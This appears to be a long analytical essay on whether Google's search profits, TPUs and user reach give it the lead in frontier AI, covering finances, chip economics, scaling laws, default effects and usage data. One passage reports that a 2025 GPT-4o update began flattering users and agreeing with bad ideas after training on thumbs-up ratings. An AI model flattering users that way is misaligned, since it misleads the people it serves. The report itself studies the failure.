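Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its earnings release, which Xinhua summarised. Google Cloud, which rents computers and AI models to businesses, contributed $11.12 billion of that. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate profit for search, but search brings in about half of the company's revenue and is probably still its largest source of profit. Cloud is growing much faster. Its profit was $3.59 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and the increase since then accounts for most of the growth in Alphabet's operating profit. A rising share of the money for AI therefore comes from selling AI and computing power.

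Alphabet's net profit is a poor measure of what it can afford. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives a net profit of $200.9 billion for the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $357.3 billion. That is 56% of revenue, a higher margin than adverts and cloud computing earn, so much of the profit was presumably a rise in the value of shares that Alphabet owns. Alphabet can't spend that gain unless it sells the shares, and the gain can reverse. In the third quarter Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments, mainly because SpaceX's share price fell.

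Alphabet's capital spending in the quarter was $51.4 billion, mostly on data centres and AI chips, as AFP reported in TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. That was more than double the figure a year earlier and equal to 81% of the quarter's search revenue, before deducting the costs of running search.

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, which left it $9.1 billion short of covering its spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. A $5.2 billion European fine explains part of the shortfall, but not all of it. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. Analysts expect it to keep spending more cash than it earns until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*.

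Loeber was right in 2025 that Google could pay for AI out of its own profits, then about $110 billion a year. Alphabet now expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, so it has to raise money from investors like everyone else. But its position is much safer, because at the end of September it had $265.1 billion in cash and securities it could sell, enough to cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter for seven years.

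Alphabet has also made $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and signed another $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to figures Rijo found in its quarterly filing. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's operations would take about five and a half years to generate enough cash for the purchase commitments alone. Those commitments run past 2031, and Alphabet evidently expects to be earning much more by then.

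### Money from outside

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised sums that Karpathy, writing in 2018, thought only a company like Tesla could provide. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, some of it conditional, and Anthropic announced $30 billion. The combined $140 billion is about 70% of Alphabet's planned capital spending this year. The two labs also have to pay staff and cover losses from this money, but they mostly rent their computers, and a billion dollars in rent pays for a year's use of data centres that cost a good deal more than that to build.

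Much of the outside money comes from other technology companies with large profits. Amazon, which has no general search engine, said in February that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investments in 2026, as much as Alphabet. Its money comes from cloud computing, online shopping and advertising on its shopping site. A search monopoly is therefore one of several ways to pay for a very large number of chips, and the companies that found other ways are willing to share their chips with Google's competitors.

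So when investors are confident, internal profits are much less of an advantage than they looked in 2018, but they should matter more when investors become nervous. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By the following February it was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Either figure is in the same range as Alphabet's commitments, but OpenAI has no search profits to cover its spending if investors lose interest.

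The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a partial test of whether search profits give Alphabet a lead in computing power. Alphabet's shares fell too, partly because investors were reacting to its spending. By the end of 29 October, the day after its results, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion less than at its peak in May, according to estimates in IBTimes Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO*. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. But Alphabet can borrow, draw on its savings or build less, and search would still be profitable.

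Anthropic listed its shares during the slump at a price that valued the company at a little over $1 trillion, so investors were still willing to pay for a leading lab. The slump makes Google's profits more valuable as insurance, but so far it hasn't cut Google's main rivals off from capital. To do that, it would have to outlast the money they have already raised, and even then Amazon and Microsoft might fund them.

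### What designing a chip saves

Google's TPU is a processor built mainly to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in training and running a language model. Nvidia's GPUs do this too, but they began as graphics chips and suit a wider range of jobs. Google can leave out features its own models don't need and design the chips, the network between them and the software together.

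Google's biggest saving from designing its own chips is avoiding Nvidia's profit. Nvidia has recently kept roughly 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of making its products. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, including $50 million for chips bought from Nvidia. If Google can get equally useful chips for $25 million, the data centre costs $75 million, and the same budget buys a third more computing power. That's a substantial advantage, but it is much smaller than the twofold difference in chip prices, because the buildings, cables, cooling and power supply cost the same. Google also has to pay its chip designers, which makes sense only if it uses a great many chips.

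Google has to pay suppliers for its TPUs, although The Straits Times' *Google, sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* describes it as a company that "does not necessarily have to pay suppliers". Google has no chip factory, so TSMC in Taiwan manufactures its TPUs, as it does Nvidia's most advanced chips. Google has also long relied on the American chip company Broadcom to help turn its designs into something a factory can make. Each TPU also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips next to the processor that supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory.

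Google can avoid Nvidia's prices and waiting list by designing its own chip, but it still has to wait for capacity at TSMC and the memory makers. When those suppliers are fully booked, more search profit doesn't immediately produce more chips. Google can outbid other buyers or pay a supplier in advance to build a new production line, which takes years.

Google seems to be in this position now. In July 2026 Pichai described how Google was dividing up its TPUs because demand was so high (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Google was using both TPUs and GPUs to serve its models to cloud customers. In October Pichai said that limited computing capacity had held back use of Gemini 4 Argon. Google also planned to rent more capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter, according to a Chinese translation of the earnings call (网易, 2026,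 *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会*). It had $265 billion in reserve, so something other than money was evidently limiting its computing capacity.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company. If Google used all of it to build better models, it would have a large lead.

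But a company may not use all the chips it owns for research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google owns 25 units of computing power. It rents 9 to cloud customers and uses 10 to run search, YouTube and the Gemini app, which leaves 6 for research and training. A lab that owns no chips but rents 12 units, and uses half of them to serve its customers, also has 6. The largest owner could therefore have no advantage in computing power for research and training, the uses that matter most for building general AI.

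Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. Researchers need the experiments to learn which methods are worth using in a large training run, but experiments are easy to postpone when chips run short.

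Some Google researchers have struggled to get enough computing power. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni as saying that "every TPU has three suitors", meaning the search business, the cloud business and the researchers. Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab, said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned theirs. In 2025 Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs of a board game who was winning. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power at Google to work on the problem, so he left and founded a start-up.

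Another researcher, Ioannis Antonoglou, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training. He and a colleague left in 2024 to work on reinforcement learning, which they correctly believed was the next important method. A third researcher, Anna Goldie, said that Google had offered her more computing power to stay, and that her new company got about as much elsewhere after raising $335 million.

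These people all left Google by choice and now run competing companies, so they have reasons to describe it as slow. Goldie's company also obtained only as much computing power as Google would have given one senior researcher, far less than a frontier lab uses. But her experience suggests that for exploratory work, a few hundred million dollars from investors can replace access to the world's largest collection of AI chips.

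Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for deciding who gets computing power. Pichai says that frontier models come first. In July he said Google first allocates the computing power it needs to compete in developing general AI, then balances the other demands. To free up capacity, Google was increasingly looking at putting TPUs in customers' data centres, or in data centres built with partners such as the investment firm Blackstone.

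A Reuters report the following month, which Dias cited and The Indian Express published as *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, gave a less orderly picture. Two of the seven people Reuters interviewed said that scarce capacity and internal disputes had left coding short of resources. Four said bureaucracy had made Google slower than its rivals to release models. Another source said senior managers in the cloud division expected Koray Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease their conflict with DeepMind over TPUs. Google declined to comment on the claims about resources.

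The sources were all anonymous, and people who are denied resources tend to think the allocation was wrong. Still, Google's models were furthest behind in coding, and Pichai has publicly acknowledged the chip shortage. If the account is right, Google had enough chips to compete in coding but assigned too few of them to it. More search profit would have helped only if Google had given the extra chips to the teams working on coding.

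Google's competitors have to make similar choices. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other models, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. A smaller company with fewer products may find such decisions easier. OpenAI didn't need a search division's agreement to close Sora, whereas Google has to keep search running while it trains models.

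### Why twice the compute is not twice the capability

Suppose Google did have twice as much computing power for training as its nearest rival. Researchers have found that a model improves steadily as its pre-training uses more calculations, but each doubling brings a smaller gain than the one before.

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

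loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Because text is partly unpredictable, no model could get its loss below 1.69, however large it was. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If a developer divides extra compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the part of the loss above 1.69 is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Doubling the compute cuts that part by about 10%.

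A model whose loss is 0.25 above the floor has a loss of 1.94, close to what the formula gives for the largest model in the DeepMind study. On average, it is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among seven equally likely ones. The last column of the table gives this number for each loss.

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.250 | 7.0 |
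| 2× | 0.225 | 6.8 |
| 10× | 0.176 | 6.5 |
| 100× | 0.123 | 6.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.4 |

Doubling the compute reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 7.0 equally likely options to 6.8. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in how the DeepMind team had fitted the formula. Correcting them makes little difference, since each doubling of compute then cuts the loss above the floor by about 12% instead of 10%.

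A small change in loss can still matter for long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. If doubling the compute cuts its mistakes by a tenth, to 0.9% per step, it succeeds 40% of the time. With ten times the original compute and mistakes at 0.7%, it succeeds about half the time. A customer would notice the second improvement but might well miss the first. It is a simplification to assume that mistakes fall in proportion to the loss, since some abilities improve suddenly and others hardly at all.

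Better methods can substitute for more compute. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, having twice a rival's compute gives a company an advantage equal to about eight months of progress in methods. Google could keep that useful lead for as long as it had twice the compute. A rival could offset it by being eight months ahead in its methods, or narrow it by copying Google's.

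Those estimates come mostly from pre-training, and developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before they answer, where the returns may be better or worse. A company with more compute can also run more of the experiments that lead to better methods, so advantages in compute and methods aren't fully separate. But Google's shortage of chips for experiments suggests it has gained less from this than its total number of chips would allow.

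A lead of ten or a hundred times in computing power could be decisive, but search profits don't seem enough to buy one while Amazon spends as much as Alphabet and investors keep funding OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Renting chips to a rival

Anthropic, whose models have been ahead of Google's in coding, runs partly on Google's chips, called TPUs. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million of them, in a deal it said was worth tens of billions of dollars. Press reports have since put its commitment to Google at $200 billion. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record* gives the backlog of signed contracts at Google's cloud division as $561 billion. If the reported commitment is right and all of it is in that backlog, Anthropic accounts for more than a third of the backlog.

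Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud division, says the company earns money from TPUs in three ways, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. It rents them out in its own cloud, sells whole systems for customers' data centres, and supplies a joint venture with Blackstone. Anthropic is among the customers that buy systems outright. Estimates of chip ownership will get harder to interpret because other companies own a growing number of Google's TPUs.

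One objection to renting chips to a competitor is that the competitor benefits first and Google's return comes later, which is a bad trade in a close race. If Google rents out chips worth $100 million for $50 million a year, it keeps $18 million after paying for electricity, staff and wear on the equipment, at the cloud division's latest operating margin of 36%. After a year it can buy $18 million worth of extra chips, but by then its rival has had a year's use of $100 million worth.

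The calculation depends on the rival having no other source of chips. Anthropic also gets chips from Amazon, which owns slightly more of it than Google does, and it can use Nvidia's. If Google ordered fewer TPUs from TSMC, Nvidia or Amazon would probably take the factory time and sell the resulting chips to the same AI labs. Google would then lose the rent while barely reducing its rivals' supply. Refusing would hurt a rival more during a severe shortage, when other suppliers have no spare chips, but Google would have to justify the refusal to a government that has already sued it over its treatment of competitors.

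Renting out TPUs also makes Google's own chips cheaper. Designing a new TPU costs about the same whether Google makes one million or three million, and larger orders get Google more attention from TSMC and the memory makers. Outside buyers pay part of the cost of the chips that train Gemini. At a 36% margin, $200 billion from Anthropic would produce about $72 billion of operating profit over the life of the contract, which would cover only about four months of Alphabet's capital spending at this year's rate. Sales of complete systems may earn a different margin from rentals.

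This gives Google less leverage over Anthropic than it might seem, because Google also depends on Anthropic. A lab can't quickly move its training to another kind of chip, since its engineers have to rewrite and retest a lot of software, so Google could cause real trouble by delivering late or raising prices when a contract ends. But a third of Google's backlog is tied to Anthropic, and Google has taken on some of the risk that Anthropic can't pay. It used a data-centre start-up called Fluidstack to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt to make that possible, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Rijo found that Alphabet's backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment had reached $98.5 billion. Google would have to pay some of those bills if the AI companies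 renting the buildings failed, so it has a strong financial interest in its competitors' survival.

Renting chips to Anthropic looks like the better choice for Google as long as Anthropic has other suppliers and Google meets its own researchers' needs first. Pichai says Google does put its researchers first, but the people who told Reuters about the coding teams say that, at least for a time, it didn't. Anthropic has also been discussing a chip of its own with Samsung. If it succeeds, it will need Google's chips less but will compete with Google for memory and factory time.

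## Whether reach wins users, and whether users improve models

Billions of people already use Google's products. This could give Google an advantage that money and chips can't, if those people take up Gemini and their use of it improves the model. The "best placed" argument depends on both steps, and the evidence for each is quite different. A company could attract an enormous audience for its chatbot but learn very little from those users that would make its next model more capable.

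### Paying people to use Bing

The best evidence on the effects of defaults comes from search engines. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a spring 2024 experiment on Americans who used desktop computers. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 completed the experiment. Before it began, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

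The researchers made one group choose a default search engine and showed them how to change the setting. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Bing, so hardly any of them were using Google just because switching was a nuisance.

The researchers offered other people money to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose a search engine again. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, and $10 raised it to 64%. Once the payments stopped, a third of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing. Two-thirds of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

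Another group was offered $10 to use Bing for only two days and then heard nothing more. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered to.

A default therefore keeps some users who forget to switch, but it also stops users from learning what the alternative is like. The researchers think this second effect matters more for Google's market share. They fitted a model to the results and used it to estimate how different policies would change Google's share of US desktop searches, counting only Google and Bing.

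| Policy | Google's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 89% |
| Chrome asks users to choose a search engine | 88% |
| Google shares its click-and-query data with Bing | 89% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74% |

Making Bing the default everywhere would leave each user worse off by an estimated $73 a year, because many would end up using a search engine they like less. Data sharing has almost no effect, and another part of the experiment suggests why. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

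The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and better educated than most Americans, and the study did not cover phones. Microsoft supplied data for it. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft's research arm, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

Defaults will probably do less for Gemini than they did for Google's search engine, because a search typed into a browser's address bar has to go somewhere, whereas people usually open a chatbot on purpose, and many use more than one. ChatGPT is also the best-known chatbot, so it is in the position that Google held in the experiment, and Gemini is in Bing's. Google's reach can get people to try Gemini who wouldn't have looked for it, much as the researchers' $10 got people to try Bing. A good many might stay, but most of the people who were paid to use Bing for two weeks went back to Google. Chatbots that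 remember their users should be harder to leave than search engines, for which the study found negligible switching costs, and this helps whichever chatbot a person used first.

### How many people use Gemini

For a long time, Google's reach through Android, Chrome and its search page did surprisingly little for Gemini. In March 2025, two years after launching its first chatbot, Google estimated that the Gemini app was getting about 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to Mehta.

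Gemini then grew from about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 750 million the following February and a billion in August 2026 (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI has over 100 million paying customers (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). A monthly user may have opened the app only once that month, so Gemini is further behind than the difference between the two totals. But Gemini's billion excludes Google's AI Mode, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own.

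Estimates of each assistant's market share vary widely depending on what they count. A Pew survey, reported in NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?* (2026), asked Americans which assistants they had ever used. Comscore (2026) counts people who visit an assistant on a desktop computer. It can also count the prompts of a panel of at least 500,000 people, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026). The analytics firm Similarweb estimates visits to assistants' websites. The marketing agency Graphite combines these estimates with Similarweb's figures for mobile apps, and *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports the results. StatCounter counts only the clicks that assistants send to other websites, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* (2026).

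| Measure (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who have ever used it, June report | 44% | 24% | not given |
| US desktop visitors, March | 33.9 million | 10.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Share of prompts in a US panel, June | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Share of website visits worldwide, October | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of website and mobile app visits worldwide, July to September | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |
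| Share of clicks sent to other websites, September | 80.5% | 10.9% | 0.95% |

Clicks are a poor measure of how much people use an assistant. On StatCounter's figures, ChatGPT's share fell from about 80% in September to under 5% in November, even though people hadn't stopped using it. ChatGPT had changed how it opened links, so websites could no longer detect where the visitors came from, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT 调整外部链接打开方式引发乌龙，Statcounter AI 机器人市场流量统计出现大幅偏差* (2026).

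Gemini's share falls from 24% of website visits to 5% once apps are included, which is harder to interpret. ChatGPT's users are mostly on phones, which explains much of the drop. Graphite's count may also miss people who call up Gemini by voice or with a button on an Android phone instead of opening the app. If the count is roughly right, Gemini gets around four visits a month for each of its billion users, while ChatGPT gets about 50 for each of its weekly users. Even if Graphite has missed most of Gemini's visits, many of the people Google has reached evidently don't use Gemini much. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) points out that Graphite sells advice on appearing in AI answers and Similarweb sells the data, so neither is disinterested.

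### Whether reach explains the growth

A marketing consultant quoted by Digiday says Gemini is growing because Google bundles it with its other products, so it picks up people "who never went looking for a chatbot". Usage figures fit this, as Gemini does much better where Google controls the operating system. Clubic's *Ça y est, Gemini vient de passer le cap du milliard d'utilisateurs* (2026) reports just over 100 million Gemini users on Apple's mobile devices, only about a tenth of Gemini's total, although iPhones are roughly a quarter of the world's smartphones.

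But Google's reach changed much less than Gemini's popularity did. Gemini's share of website visits rose from 7.3% to 26.7% in the year to spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026). It surged around the turn of the year, soon after Google released Gemini 3. By October it had slipped to 24.2%, although Google still had all its phones and browsers. Google was replacing its old voice assistant with Gemini over this period, so its reach wasn't constant, but the timing suggests that a better model helped Google win more users through the reach it already had.

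Claude is a useful comparison with Gemini because Anthropic has no phone operating system, browser or search engine. In the first half of 2026, Claude's share of prompts in Comscore's panel rose from 2% to 11%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. On Graphite's figures, Claude accounted for 26% of the visits that the six largest assistants added in a year and ChatGPT for 59%, leaving about 15% at most for Gemini.

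Google's reach probably gave Gemini tens or hundreds of millions of users it wouldn't otherwise have had, once the model was good enough to keep them. That reach didn't win Google the market while its product was weaker, and Microsoft's reach has been similarly disappointing for Copilot.

### Gemini inside Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for Apple's next AI models, including those behind a new version of Siri. Apple said it had evaluated the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

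Apple pays Google to use Gemini in Siri, the reverse of their search deal, in which Google pays Apple for traffic. People often count the Siri deal as another victory for Google's distribution, but Siri's users see Apple's product, and many won't know that it uses Gemini. Under the terms announced in January, the models run on Apple's devices and on servers that Apple controls, so Google wouldn't get the conversations to train on. Google does get income and a very good advertisement for Gemini, and it kept the contract from going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

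An existing relationship with Apple may have helped Google win the deal with Apple, as may an ability to run models cheaply. But OpenAI had a relationship with Apple too, since Siri could already pass questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI also had deals with T-Mobile and Yahoo by 2025, according to Mehta. His ban on exclusive contracts for the Gemini app should leave room for more deals like these. The value of placement varies a lot, though. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users couldn't wake it by voice.

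### Businesses that pay

Reach seems to matter less in winning businesses, even though Google sells them Gemini alongside Gmail and its office software. A developer choosing a model for a company's software can try several on the company's own tasks and use whichever does best.

Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, put Google third in business spending in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic about a third of the market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%, but those figures also come from Menlo, so they don't independently confirm the ranking.

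Revenue is a better check because it doesn't depend on an investor's survey. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in total revenue by July 2026 because of its business customers. ChatGPT's audience was still many times larger than Claude's. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI made business customers a priority in late 2025 and has since closed part of the gap. This evidence makes Menlo's high estimate for Anthropic more believable, but it doesn't confirm that Google is third, because Alphabet doesn't separately publish what businesses spend on Gemini.

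### What conversations teach a model

The other half of the argument is that this use improves the models. Users can contribute in post-training, and OpenAI described an early version of the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022).

OpenAI's contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

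OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human-written answers and rankings. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so early users did help. But about 40 contractors wrote the example answers and did the ranking, and the largest set of prompts had only 33,000. At their March 2025 rates, ChatGPT received that many queries in less than three seconds and Gemini in about 20.

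Training on human feedback mostly made GPT-3 better at doing what people asked, and made it slightly worse at some standard language tests. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before this kind of training and 74.0% after it. An assistant that follows instructions is far more useful than one that doesn't, but the model had nearly all of its knowledge and reasoning ability before the training.

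Ratings from ordinary users can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and found that the model had started to flatter people and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People like agreement, so ratings collected from a billion users would still favor it.

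Coding sessions are more promising because they provide a lot of evidence about whether the model's work was good. The programmer keeps or deletes the code, the tests pass or fail, and the programmer often explains exactly what went wrong in a follow-up message. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions, updating the model several times a day. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is a real data feedback loop, but it taught the model when to offer a suggestion, which is a much narrower skill than designing a program. Cursor also achieved this without a search engine or a phone operating system.

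ChatGPT is also collecting something close to search data. OpenAI says it handles about one search-like query for every five that Google does. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company hasn't explained the comparison and that one conversation can count as several searches. An older outside estimate was 12%. Even 12% of Google's volume is about as much as all of its rival search engines handle combined, based on StatCounter's worldwide shares. This data should help OpenAI build its own index, and it reduces the advantage Google gets from having the only large record of rare questions.

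### Tasks that a computer can check

The largest measured gains in post-training have come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training raised DeepSeek's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% and needed no users. The result isn't directly comparable to GPT-4's 0.3 points, because the tests were different and DeepSeek was training for exactly this kind of problem. Still, nobody seems to have published a reasoning gain of that size from chat logs.

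Automatic checking works less well on tasks with no clear right answer, such as writing a legal memo or planning a department's reorganisation. Experts' corrections are valuable for these tasks, and a company with many professional users sees many such corrections. It can also use its logs to find the tasks its model fails at, then build checkable versions of them to train on. This is probably the strongest argument for usage data, since it combines what the company learns from users with automatic checking.

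Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in one query out of every 100,000. On the March 2025 figures, ChatGPT would have had 12,000 cases a day and Gemini 1,400, and either is more than enough for an engineer to diagnose the fault. If the mistake occurred once in 100 million queries, ChatGPT would have had 12 cases a day and Gemini one or two, so Gemini would have needed about nine days to collect what ChatGPT collected in one. That is a handicap, but it would not prevent a company from competing, provided that both have similar users asking similar things.

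The kind of user matters more, and consumer reach may bring in the wrong kind. Even a billion people asking for recipes and birthday messages won't provide much data that helps a model learn to maintain a large program. People who do that work are often at companies whose contracts keep their data out of training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so winning those customers doesn't automatically bring the right to train on their data.

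### What OpenAI got from its early lead

ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of the theory. It had a huge head start in users. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT still had 85% of US chatbot use in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. If conversations improved models a lot, OpenAI's models should have pulled steadily further ahead.

Judge Mehta found that by the remedies hearing in spring 2025, AI companies were constantly trading the lead in model quality. That January, DeepSeek's R1 had come close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model before most people outside China had heard of DeepSeek. Anthropic had become a leader in coding even though it didn't train on consumers' chats by default until it changed its policy in August 2025. But that change suggests user data has some value. Anthropic told users that their chats and coding sessions would help improve its models'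 coding and reasoning, and it presumably wouldn't have risked annoying them if it didn't expect the data to help.

The market also hasn't tipped towards OpenAI, as it would with a strong data feedback loop. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from 77.6% to 53.7% in the year to spring 2026. Its share is much larger when mobile apps are included, but Graphite's growth figures imply that this share also fell, from about 89% to 81% in the year to September. This resembles the weak version of the worked example, in which a large lead in data slowly shrinks. OpenAI might have done worse without its users' data. Outsiders can't rule this out, because no lab has published a comparison between a frontier model trained with its chat logs and one trained without them.

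OpenAI's more than 100 million paying customers help cover the cost of chips, and the size of its audience makes it easier to persuade investors to cover the rest. Google relies much less on Gemini's users for funding because it already has income from search.

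## Google's record at the frontier, 2017 to 2026

Google has had the search engine, the users and the profits since before language models became useful, so its record is the most direct test of whether those assets produce the best AI. In nine years the company invented the central technique, kept its chatbots from the public, fell about a year behind OpenAI, led twice for a few weeks, fell behind again and came back in October 2026 with Gemini 4. Because Google had these assets throughout, something else must explain most of the changes in its position.

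### A discovery that needed little of what Google owned

Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier language software read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. Details from early words faded, and the chip had to finish each word before starting the next.

A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the second matters to the first. The transformer turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. In "The dog chased the cart until it broke", a trained model can give "cart" most of the weight when it processes "it". A chip can calculate all the scores at once,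 which made it practical to train far larger models.

The researchers tested the design on translation, using a public collection of about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia GPUs. Many universities could have afforded that, and the work required no search logs. Google's contribution was to employ many good researchers and let them try things, which fits Arrow's view that a large corporation can afford many risky projects.

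"Attention Is All You Need" made the transformer public, and OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. Google quickly applied the transformer to its existing business, and by late 2019 it was using one called BERT to interpret search queries.

### Chatbots that stayed inside the company

Shazeer, one of the eight, then helped build a chatbot called Meena, which Google described in a paper in January 2020. At its developer conference in May 2021, Google demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, by having it answer questions as the planet Pluto. The public couldn't use either. According to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer left in 2021 after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, and co-founded the chatbot start-up Character.AI.

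Google showed LaMDA a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a lack of data, chips or skill can't explain why Google didn't release a chatbot first. Incentives explain it better. Google had little reason to hurry while no rival was offering a chatbot, because its own could have taken business from its search engine (the replacement effect). Releasing LaMDA would also have put Google's reputation for accurate answers at risk, because the model made things up.

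These two reasons are hard to tell apart because either would explain a delay. But accuracy can't have been the only obstacle, since Google opened a chatbot to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release, when chatbots still made things up.

### A year behind GPT-4

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced their own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In the launch demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The demonstration cost Alphabet about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Bard's.

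The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how much stronger one model is than another. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. Harder benchmarks count for more because they are better evidence of general ability. Epoch AI explains that the scores have no meaning on their own, and it sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

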